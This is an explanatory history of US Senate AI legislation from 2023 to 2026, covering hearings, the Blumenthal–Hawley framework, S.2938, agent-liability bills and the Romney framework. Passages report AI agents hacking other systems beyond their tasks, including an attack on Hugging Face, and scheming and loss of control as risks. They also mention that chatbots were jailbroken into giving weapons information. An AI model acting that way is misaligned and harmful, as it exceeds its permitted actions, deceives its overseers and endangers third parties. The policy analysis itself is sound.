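Because some people would ignore any rules, Bengio also wanted research on how to defend society against a rogue AI. He proposed several highly secure laboratories in different countries, run by non-profit organisations under shared oversight. The laboratories could try different approaches, and if one of the governments stopped being democratic, it would not be the only one with power over a superhuman system. Bengio suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He wanted all countries, including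 China, to agree on basic safety rules, but would share some of the defensive research only with trusted partners. Researchers might need to build something dangerous to study defences against it, and Bengio acknowledged that the work could create the problem it was meant to solve.

Russell had worked for a decade on how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He described the "King Midas problem", named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine may pursue exactly the goal it was given, with terrible results, because the people who set it left something out. In his example, companies trained social media software to maximise clicks, and it learned to manipulate users. Language models worried him more, because nobody knows what goals they have picked up from imitating human writing.

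He supported a national agency and licensing, but he stressed recall most. A law would list unacceptable behaviours for an AI system, such as breaking into other computers, copying itself, helping terrorists build biological weapons or defaming real people. If a system did any of these, regulators would remove it from the market until its developer could show that it would never do so again.

Russell thought this would also change how companies spend their money. By his figures, companies working towards artificial general intelligence were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds scientific research. No public programme could match that, but a company that risked losing its product would have to spend its own money on understanding how the product worked.

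Recall is a better incentive than a fine, which a rich company can treat as a running cost. However, the standard was probably impossible to meet in 2023. Russell said that the inner workings of language models were a mystery, so no developer could have proved that its model would never defame anyone again. If applied strictly, his rule might have removed every major chatbot from sale. Russell accepted that developers would find the rule too hard, but said this was no excuse. A legislator could keep most of the incentive by reserving recall for the most serious behaviours on Russell's list.

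Blumenthal had seen consumers ignore recalls when he was Connecticut's attorney general, and he wanted an enforcer, "a cop on the AI beat". All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. Earlier in the hearing, witnesses had also nodded when he asked the panel to support a private right of action, which he presented as protection against an agency captured by its industry.

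### Models that nobody can take back

A developer can recall a chatbot that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can use the weights to run the model. Amodei explained that a company in control of its model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, and that it loses these abilities after publishing the weights.

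Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about its LLaMA model, whose first version had spread beyond its intended users. Bengio warned that although training a large model might cost $100 million, adapting a published one to produce propaganda or deepfakes was very cheap. As an immediate step, he wanted governments to stop companies from publishing more large models. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, as they have in medicine. Amodei saw no serious danger in small and medium-sized open models and only limited risk in the ones already published, but he feared the next few years. Russell wanted publishers of open models to face liability, and compared them to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much in one place.

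Nobody on the panel argued for open release, although Bengio said he had supported open-source software throughout his career. Hawley had opened by saying that the real nightmare was AI under the control of one, two or three corporations, and he questioned Amodei closely about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company. He should have been interested in the argument that published models are one of the few ways for outsiders to avoid depending on those corporations. A ban on releasing the largest models would reduce the danger Bengio described but increase the concentration of control that worried Hawley, and no one at the hearing weighed the two.

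Hawley's questions to Amodei about chips were better founded. Amodei said that a very large share of chips passed through Taiwan at some stage, and Hawley asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Russell answered that if it happened the next day, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Amodei added that moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, and that he expected the most frightening uses of AI to arrive sooner.

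Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the witnesses and senators for discussing existential risk substantively. The praise was fair, and the discussion was a real change from May, but elections, scams, music royalties and underpaid data workers in Kenya still took up much of the afternoon.

### Three verdicts on the framework

The September hearing took place the week after the framework's release and the day before the Senate working group's first closed forum on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Blumenthal displayed the framework on a poster and said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He later said he could trace its proposals to particular comments by Altman and other witnesses.

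Smith welcomed it most warmly, calling it a strong step in the right direction and endorsing its two central ideas: licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and an independent agency to oversee them. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not enough by itself, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving medicines and would need its own AI experts. Smith also wanted "safety brakes", modelled on household circuit breakers, for any AI that controls a power grid, a water supply or self-driving cars.

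Some of his other proposals would have suited Microsoft. He wanted powerful models to run in secure data centres whose operators verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) records that he also called for licensing the companies that provide cloud infrastructure. Microsoft was one of the largest and could expect to qualify. These rules might still be sensible, because data centres are easier to inspect than software, but they would favour established cloud companies over new ones.

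Hawley was reluctant to rely on Microsoft's good intentions. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which both men believed was 13, and reminded him that the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day and that a 14-year-old might use such a tool to learn algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith said this was the reason for a licensing obligation, and Hawley pointed out that none existed.

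Dally was more doubtful about the dangers the July hearing had focused on. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". He argued that a model takes an input and produces an output, and can do no harm unless somebody connects that output to something harmful. People therefore decide how much power to give a model, he said, and for any critical task they should keep a human between the model and the action.

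Dally was describing what careful users would do, and his advice is good for a hospital or a power company. But as an argument that loss of control cannot happen, it assumes that everyone will follow it. Users of Auto-GPT had already connected a chatbot to the internet and let it act on its own. Amodei had told the subcommittee in July that such systems did not work very well yet but showed where the technology was going. Bengio and Russell were worried about careless or hostile users, and about systems capable enough to mislead the person checking them.

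Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk fields might need stricter licensing, but he opposed the idea that the United States could control the technology by itself. He said that the algorithms were public, that even a very large model would fit on a USB drive, and that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint". If foreign customers could not buy Nvidia's chips, he argued, they would buy someone else's, programmers would start writing software for those chips, and American leadership would move abroad.

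Amodei had argued nearly the opposite in July, when he named chips and the machines that make them among the real bottlenecks in AI production. The two claims partly concern different periods, since a restriction can slow a country down for years even if it eventually encourages a rival industry. Dally's point about software also suggests that customers could not switch quickly, and Nvidia had an interest in selling its chips abroad. Smith acknowledged that striking a balance was difficult but said that "somebody else will" was a poor excuse for a sale that would help violate people's rights.

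Hartzog thought most existing AI policy consisted of half measures, by which he meant steps that are necessary but insufficient and that give a false impression of having solved the problem. He named three:

- Transparency may reveal how a system works without making anyone answer for the harm it does.
- Reducing bias may produce a tool that works equally well on everybody and is therefore more effective for surveillance or manipulation.
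- Ethical principles cost a company little, and it has no reason to follow them when they reduce its profits.

He made a similar criticism of audits, assessments and certifications, saying companies can turn them into box-ticking exercises. He proposed instead that Congress regulate how companies design their systems and impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that customers cannot sign away. He also said Congress should ask whether a system should exist before considering safeguards, and should completely ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance of public places.

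Hartzog praised the framework for combining many different tools, but his criticism applies to part of it. A licence that depends on audits is only as reliable as those audits, and Amodei had admitted that the science behind them was in its infancy. Mazie Hirono raised a fair objection to Hartzog's argument, saying that AI was everywhere and that she was not sure what a full measure would look like. Hartzog's bans address her concern for surveillance and policing, where legislators can name the practice to forbid, but they are less helpful for a general-purpose model, whose dangerous uses nobody can list in advance.

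### Who would need a licence

Altman had told the subcommittee in May that licences should apply above some threshold of capability. Jon Ossoff returned to the subject in September because a bill would have to define exactly what it regulated. He asked whether a law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level. Smith called this one of the critical questions but had no answer. He described an academic who builds a small open model that does only four things well, one of which might help create the next pandemic virus. A threshold based on size would miss this model unless it was set so low that it burdened thousands of harmless projects. Dally preferred to judge models by their use, so that one choosing medical procedures would face stricter rules than one controlling a building's temperature. IBM's Christina Montgomery had taken a similar approach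 in May.

Ossoff then asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it would be mostly for deployment, and compared it to the certificate that Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new aircraft. A developer might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, but would not need permission to start one. Dally agreed that governments could regulate deployment more effectively than creation, since developers could always train their models somewhere else.

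Licensing only deployment would not address the theft of an unreleased model, a danger Amodei had raised in July. A development licence could, but it would also give officials a say over researchers' experiments, and Dally warned that this could drive the best researchers abroad. Ossoff asked how any of this could work without international law, since a dangerous model is so easy to carry across a border. Smith expected like-minded governments to coordinate first. Hartzog feared that trying to track every copy of every model would require unprecedented surveillance and still fail.

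John Kennedy doubted that his colleagues could settle such questions soon. He said most senators knew little more about AI than that it could make life better if it did not make it worse first. He said the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill that looked as if "somebody designed it on purpose", and would probably take "baby steps". One such step was his existing bill with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, which would give consumers the right to know when AI had produced what they were seeing and who owned the system.

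## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, and Smith, Dally and Hartzog discussed it at the September hearing. It is only about 500 words long. Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year.

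The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has five paragraphs. In the first, the senators proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body. The other four cover legal accountability, national security and exports, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. The senators did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although the July witnesses had spent much of their time on both. The oversight body could have tested models for these dangers, but the harms in the text are more familiar, such as invasions of privacy, deepfakes and election interference.

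### Registration, licences and audits

Companies would have to register with the oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. In May, Altman had wanted to regulate by capability and Montgomery by use, and the senators did both. They left out Marcus's idea of reviewing products according to how many people they would reach.

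To hold a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning control over the data it collects and uses
- reporting of adverse incidents

Crowell & Moring read the framework as requiring companies both to register and to obtain a licence. This is the natural reading because the relevant paragraph's heading refers to a licensing regime, though the senators did not explicitly say that every registered company needs a licence.

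The body could audit companies seeking licences. Read literally, this power would end once a company had its licence, though legislative drafters would surely have corrected that. The body would also work with other enforcers and report on AI's economic effects, including its effects on jobs. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. The body's staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit industry capture and the "revolving door" through which officials take jobs with companies they used to regulate. These rules partly addressed Hawley's objection in May that companies end up controlling their regulators.

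### Releasing a GPT-4-class model

The framework would clearly apply to a company that had trained a model about as capable as GPT-4 and wanted to release it, because the senators used GPT-4 as their example of a "sophisticated" model. A company with a somewhat weaker model could not be sure whether it was covered. The senators gave no compute threshold or test score for "sophisticated," nor any way of updating the standard. GPT-4 was at the frontier in September 2023 but did not stay there, so a law tied to that example would have covered more companies every year.

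The company now has to register, but it is unclear when. The rule applies to companies "developing" models, which suggests they should register before the model is finished. But the only testing in the framework comes before deployment, and nothing requires permission to start training. On balance, the requirement looks like a deployment licence, the kind Smith favoured.

The framework would make a licence conditional on the developer maintaining a testing programme. Blumenthal and Hawley did not specify who would choose the tests, what result would be bad enough to prevent release, or what would be grounds for refusing a licence. Read literally, the condition would allow a company to discover that its model helps people make a pathogen, record the result properly and still qualify. The senators cannot have wanted that, but to close the gap, Congress would have to decide how much danger is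 too much, which is the hardest part of any licensing law.

The oversight body may then audit the company. It has no deadline for a decision, and the company has no stated right of appeal. The body could therefore keep a product off the market for years without refusing it, though a short deadline might lead it to approve models it had not understood.

Once licensed, a company that runs the model on its own servers must tell users and business customers about the model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and report serious incidents. The framework offers no guidance on publishing the weights.

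The framework also doesn't specify where in the government the body would sit or who would fund it. It calls the body independent, which could describe a new commission or an office with some protection inside an existing department. The lack of a budget is surprising, since Blumenthal had warned in May about underfunded agencies.

### The other four parts

The senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to take legal action against a company when its AI system breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms". A cognizable harm is one that a court will accept as grounds for a case, so this last category is partly circular. A bill would have had to settle whether, for example, a false medical answer counted.

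It would also have had to choose a standard of liability. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company must pay even if it was careful. The senators did not choose a standard or divide responsibility between the developer of a model and a business that builds a product on it, but they wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. They also called for direct bans on sexually explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

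The framework's single sentence on national security calls on Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. Dally doubted that such controls would work. The senators did not spell out that, unless Congress made an exception, a strict ban on transferring advanced models to adversaries would also stop Americans from publishing the weights of those models, because people in China could download them.

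Besides the disclosures to customers, the transparency section would give users a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

The last part requires "safety brakes" when companies use AI in high-risk or consequential situations. Smith used the same phrase for emergency shut-offs, but the senators gave milder examples. People would learn when AI had made a decision about them, especially an unfavourable one, and could ask a human to review it. Consumers would also control how AI systems use their personal data, and Congress would set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

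### The attempt to settle Section 230 separately

Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed one part of the framework in the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S.1993), introduced on 14 June 2023, four weeks after Altman's hearing. Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023) noted that legal experts and lawmakers already questioned whether Section 230 immunity, meant for users' posts, extended to AI-created works. The sponsors therefore presented their bill as a clarification. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, gave deepfakes of real people as an example of a harm the bill was meant to address.

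The bill went to the Commerce Committee the same day, and ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no committee action after that. On 13 December 2023, Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting. Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reports that Cruz objected because no committee had considered the bill and he feared that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation. Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad but preferred to reform it. Hawley replied that he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents.

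Opposition had been building outside the Senate too. Two days earlier, the think tank TechFreedom had organised a letter against the bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists among the signatories the American Civil Liberties Union, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that also signed, complained in *Sen. Hawley fast tracks bill to strip generative AI of Section 230* that the bill would create liability for autocorrect, grammar tools and photo editors as well as chatbots.

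This objection has some force because, as Tech Policy Press summarises the bill, a service would lose its immunity if the conduct behind a claim involved the use or provision of generative AI. If a man wrote a defamatory post himself and used the website's built-in AI tool to correct his commas, the website could lose its immunity even though the AI contributed nothing to the defamation. A narrower bill could have removed immunity only for harmful material that the AI itself produced.

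Hawley's phrase about courtroom doors also overstated what S.1993 would do. The bill would have removed a defence but not created a right to sue, so a parent would still have needed grounds to sue under some other law that the company had broken. The framework's private right of action was meant to provide those grounds. S.1993 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What an agency would have to know

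In June 2023 the head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software. CSET later criticised the framework's licensing plan on practical grounds, arguing in its comments that the government would first have to define AI safety, responsibility and the harms that companies must reduce before release. It suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms from AI systems.

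Blumenthal and Hawley had published the framework as an outline to attract comments, and at the September hearing Blumenthal disclaimed any "pride of ownership". That is a reasonable defence of a first draft against the charge of vagueness, but it also means that people who praised the framework had not necessarily agreed to the same law. Microsoft, for example, could support licensing without accepting any particular test that its models might fail.

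CSET's suggestion would help more with harms that have already occurred than with those that have not. A regulator can learn from a record of past incidents how facial recognition goes wrong, because the technology has gone wrong many times, but the record can't include a first AI-assisted biological attack before it happens. For that kind of danger, the agency would need experiments like those Amodei had described in July.

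The sequence was also a problem, because developers would have to report incidents as a condition of their licences, but the agency would need those reports to set the conditions. An obvious solution is to start with registration, testing and reporting, and add licences once officials know what to look for. Blumenthal and Hawley took roughly this approach in 2025.

### Small companies and open models

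The suspicion that licensing would protect incumbents applied to this framework as much as to Altman's proposal, and the rule for high-risk uses strengthened it. Few small companies can afford to train a rival to GPT-4, but a company with five employees can sell facial recognition software, and the senators would have required it to run the same four programmes as Microsoft. The senators could reply that a small company's software can get an innocent person arrested just as easily as a large company's. Even so, a bill could have adjusted the paperwork to company size without lowering the safety standard.

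Open models are a harder case because two of the four licence conditions, risk management and incident reporting, depend on the developer still controlling its product. Withdrawing a licence would not recall published copies, so the agency would have to do all its work before release. It could, for example, test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

Supporters of open release think the benefits justify the loss of control. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and increase transparency. The transparency argument is a good one, because outsiders can study published weights directly, whereas under the framework they would have depended on what developers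 disclosed.

Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who credited AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, to researchers' freedom to release imperfect models openly. But AlphaFold is not a general-purpose model, so it would have needed a licence under the framework only if Congress had counted biological research as a high-risk use.

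Amodei doubted the companies' claim about defence and thought open models were more likely to have the opposite effect. The same Taiwanese report mentions a test of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mindgard, a British security firm, got it to produce dangerous information on terrorist plots, cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. The test shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the instructions would have worked. Safeguards also fail in closed models, but a company running a closed model can repair the fault for everyone.

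Kimi K3 also shows the limits of an American licence, because Moonshot can publish a model in China without US government approval and Americans can then download it. Licensing open models therefore makes most sense when American developers are clearly ahead and tests have found a severe danger, since even a delay of several months would then be worthwhile. For ordinary open models, licensing would burden American developers and do little to reduce the risk.

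### One regulator or several

Montgomery and others wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in the fields they knew. A banking regulator understands lending, which an expert in language models may not. Some general laws already apply to AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could support civil cases over AI. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said the same of state tort law, which lets people sue over injuries.

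These laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they make no one responsible for examining a general-purpose model before it spreads across banking, medicine and other fields. There is a strong argument for having one body examine such models, because ten agencies testing the same model would compete for the same few specialists and might reach different conclusions.

The case for a new oversight body is much weaker for the framework's other group of licensees, companies that build AI for high-risk uses. If Congress counted lending as a high-risk use, a company selling loan-approval software to banks might need a licence from the new body while the banks still answered to their existing regulators. The senators required the body to cooperate with other enforcers but did not decide who would prevail in a disagreement. Their plan would have been simpler and easier to defend if the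 new body had overseen only general-purpose models and left particular uses to the agencies that already supervised them.

### The full bill that never came

Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce the comprehensive bill in 2023 or 2024. AGORA's copy of the framework, collected in September 2024, is still the original outline. From 2025 they took up parts of the framework in separate bills, sometimes with other partners.

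The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work without clear consent, Townhall reported. Hawley joined Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office.

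The framework's provisions on children advanced furthest in the Senate. Under the GUARD Act, *S. 3062* (2025), companies would have to verify the ages of chatbot users and could not offer AI companions to minors. The bill has a calendar number, so a committee had reported it. Neither S. 1993 nor the senators' bill on frontier models got that far.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

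Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings and scientists cleared for classified work.

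The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's executive order. GPT-4, the framework's example of a model needing a licence, used less than a quarter of that by the estimate quoted earlier, so the bill would not cover it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law, so changing the threshold would be about as difficult as passing a new bill.

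The definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties would begin early. It also includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, which might cover a small company adapting a large open model. Developers would have to participate in the programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and training details. Those who failed to do so could not deploy the system. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

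The programme would offer standardised and classified tests, with teams of attackers as skilled as real adversaries. It would look for evidence of several kinds of "adverse AI incident", among them:

- loss of control
- weaponisation by an adversary
- threats to critical infrastructure
- serious erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives the people who design or operate it

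Some of the definitions are very broad. The definition of loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would qualify. A department trying to count serious incidents would need to narrow this definition considerably.

Most importantly, a developer would not have to pass any test. The bill allows deployment once the developer is participating and has supplied what the department requested, and it does not state that testing must finish first. A company could receive a report identifying a severe danger and release the model the next day without breaking the law. S.2938 therefore provides for review before deployment but gives no power to forbid a release on safety grounds.

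| Subject | Framework, 2023 | S.2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; models for high-risk uses | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Overseer | An independent body, place and budget unstated | A programme in the Department of Energy |
| Permission | A licence, with no stated grounds for refusal | No licence; deployment only for developers that take part and supply information |
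| Testing | Developers maintain their own programmes | The government offers tests, some classified |
| Inspection | Audits of licence applicants | Access to code, data and weights on request |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Open release counts as deployment |
| Penalty | Unstated | At least $1 million a day |
| Lawsuits and Section 230 | Private right of action; no immunity for AI | Neither |
| Export limits | Yes | No |
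| Public disclosure | Duties to users and a public database | Reports to developers and Congress |
| Consumers and children | Human review, data control, limits for children | No specific rules |
| Duration | Unstated | Seven years unless Congress renews it |

The senators had not given up on licensing. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. The plan would also cover whether the country needed a new agency, and the department would update it every year. The senators had proposed the licence and the agency first in 2023, but now they wanted to collect evidence before Congress decided, which meets much of CSET's criticism.

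Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new money. It also called the combination of compulsory disclosure and heavy fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The prediction is reasonable, because the department's plan would give Congress most of what it needed to write a licensing law, but "certain" is too strong, since Congress would still have to pass that law.

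Reason also claimed that the department could nationalise a company's technology if it judged the risks high enough, and that this would discourage innovation. The bill tells the programme to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in most tasks and might escape their control. The programme must consider nationalisation as one option, but the bill does not let the department carry it out. A company might still worry that the government was drawing up such plans while holding a copy of its weights.

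### The letter of September 2026

S.2938 went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists that referral as the bill's latest action. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quoted their claim that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage such systems could do. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The senators added that industry-led evaluations "are not enough."

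The incidents strengthen the case for outside testing, but S.2938 might not have prevented the best known of them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that a research model for internal use was mainly responsible. The strongest rule in S.2938 applies to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. If the model was above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to take part in the programme, and government testers might have noticed the problem. But the bill contains no power to stop a training run or make a company isolate one properly.

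House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Separate bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The next day, at a hearing that Hawley chaired, Blumenthal again urged support for S.2938 and dismissed a voluntary safety accord that technology executives had just signed at the White House. President Trump had called the accord "morally binding". Blumenthal answered that companies could simply stop being morally bound, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

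### Hawley's return to liability

At the hearing, Hawley argued for legal liability, the remedy he had preferred in May 2023. In a Washington Post article the day before, he had proposed making companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. He told the subcommittee that agents are products, so their makers should pay if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Asked about warnings of human extinction, he did not take a side. He said only that companies could not describe their products as out of control and then escape responsibility, the news site MeriTalk reported.

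On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. The first covers operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. The second makes developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to build reasonable safeguards for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could go to court to block offenders. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

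Hawley's bill addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law already lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access. An AI agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The agent has no intention in the usual legal sense, and the company running it may not know what it has done. Under the bill, a prosecutor could focus on what the company knew about the agent and what precautions it took.

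Reason objected to the AI LEAD Act by comparing AI developers to gun manufacturers, who are not to blame when somebody else commits murder. That comparison is more persuasive for a chatbot whose user wants to do harm than for an agent that attacks a stranger's computer when nobody told it to.

Proving responsibility could still be difficult. Keith (2026) reported in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that speakers at an October panel for congressional staff and others warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent had broken the law. They also saw a problem with open-source models that several people have modified. For civil cases, Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would remove the need to argue about their precautions.

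Hawley's two bills would work better together. If government testers had warned a developer that its model could hack, the developer could hardly claim in court that it had no reason to know. The tests would also help judges decide which safeguards were reasonable. Without test results, a court would have to work this out after the damage, largely from the company's own records. The new bill is narrower than the framework, though, because it covers hacking but not false medical advice, discrimination or help with biological weapons.

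Dickinson Wright still described the AI Agent Accountability Act as a proposal on 9 November 2026. That bill and S.2938 will lapse with the current Congress unless they pass first. Democrats have won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027, so Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, he said he hoped the two parties could find common ground in the next Congress on "addressing catastrophic risk".

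## The Romney group's framework and bill of 2024

Romney, Reed, Moran and King built their framework around biological weapons, which Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework did not mention, and around chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. They left almost every other harm to other legislation. They presented the framework on 16 April 2024 in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to the four members of the Senate AI working group. Eight months later they and Hassan introduced S.5616, which has deadlines, a budget and prison terms. The bill replaced the licence they had first proposed with a power to forbid a release.

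At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Romney said he was "more terrified about AI" than persuaded that it would make everything better, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

### The evidence in the letter

The senators cited many official warnings, from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and others, that advanced AI could help an enemy develop weapons. Their other evidence included testimony to Congress. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Jeff Alstott had testified to another committee that the government might lack the legal powers to respond.

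The third kind was experimental. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that language models could assist with biological and chemical research, and had raised concerns about illicit use. Work by the RAND Corporation, Gryphon Scientific and a group with members from MIT and Harvard suggested that some models could help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out an attack. The writer Matt Korda had tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Korda noted that the first answers contained information widely available online, although further questions produced more precise estimates.

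The senators also conceded that a determined person, especially one with training, could already find much of the information on biology. They worried about a single tool that would gather it for untrained people who typed simple questions. The worry is plausible, but the letter contains no measurement of how much further such people got with a chatbot than with a search engine. The evidence justified testing the models, and the bill later based its test on that comparison.

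### The framework's three stages

The framework applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took this threshold from President Biden's executive order and wanted the government to re-evaluate it regularly. They also proposed duties at three stages of a model's life cycle.

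At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use to the overseer and check who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. At the development stage, a developer would notify the overseer before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from leaks and theft.

The developer would need a licence to deploy the model. The overseer would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licences would come in tiers, so a developer could publish the weights of a low-risk model but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers addressed the problem, which Blumenthal and Hawley had not, that a model may be safe enough on its developer's own servers but too dangerous to publish.

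The senators did not choose an overseer. They offered four options:

- a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security
- the Department of Commerce, using its standards institute and its export control bureau
- the Department of Energy, with its national laboratories
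- a new agency

The bill's sponsors chose the Commerce Department but borrowed from the other options. S.5616 would create a new office inside the department and require eight other bodies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, to lend it staff. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, the sponsors also regarded their pre-deployment evaluations as similar to CFIUS.

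| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S.5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber | The same, plus radiological |
| Hardware | Report large purchases or use; check customers | Report large data centres; check foreign customers |
| Before training | Notify the overseer | No explicit duty to notify |
| Before release | Obtain a licence | Run an evaluation and notify the office, which may forbid the release |
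| Levels of release | Open, limited or vetted customers only | None |
| Changes to the threshold | Regular re-evaluation | Commerce recommends, Congress decides |

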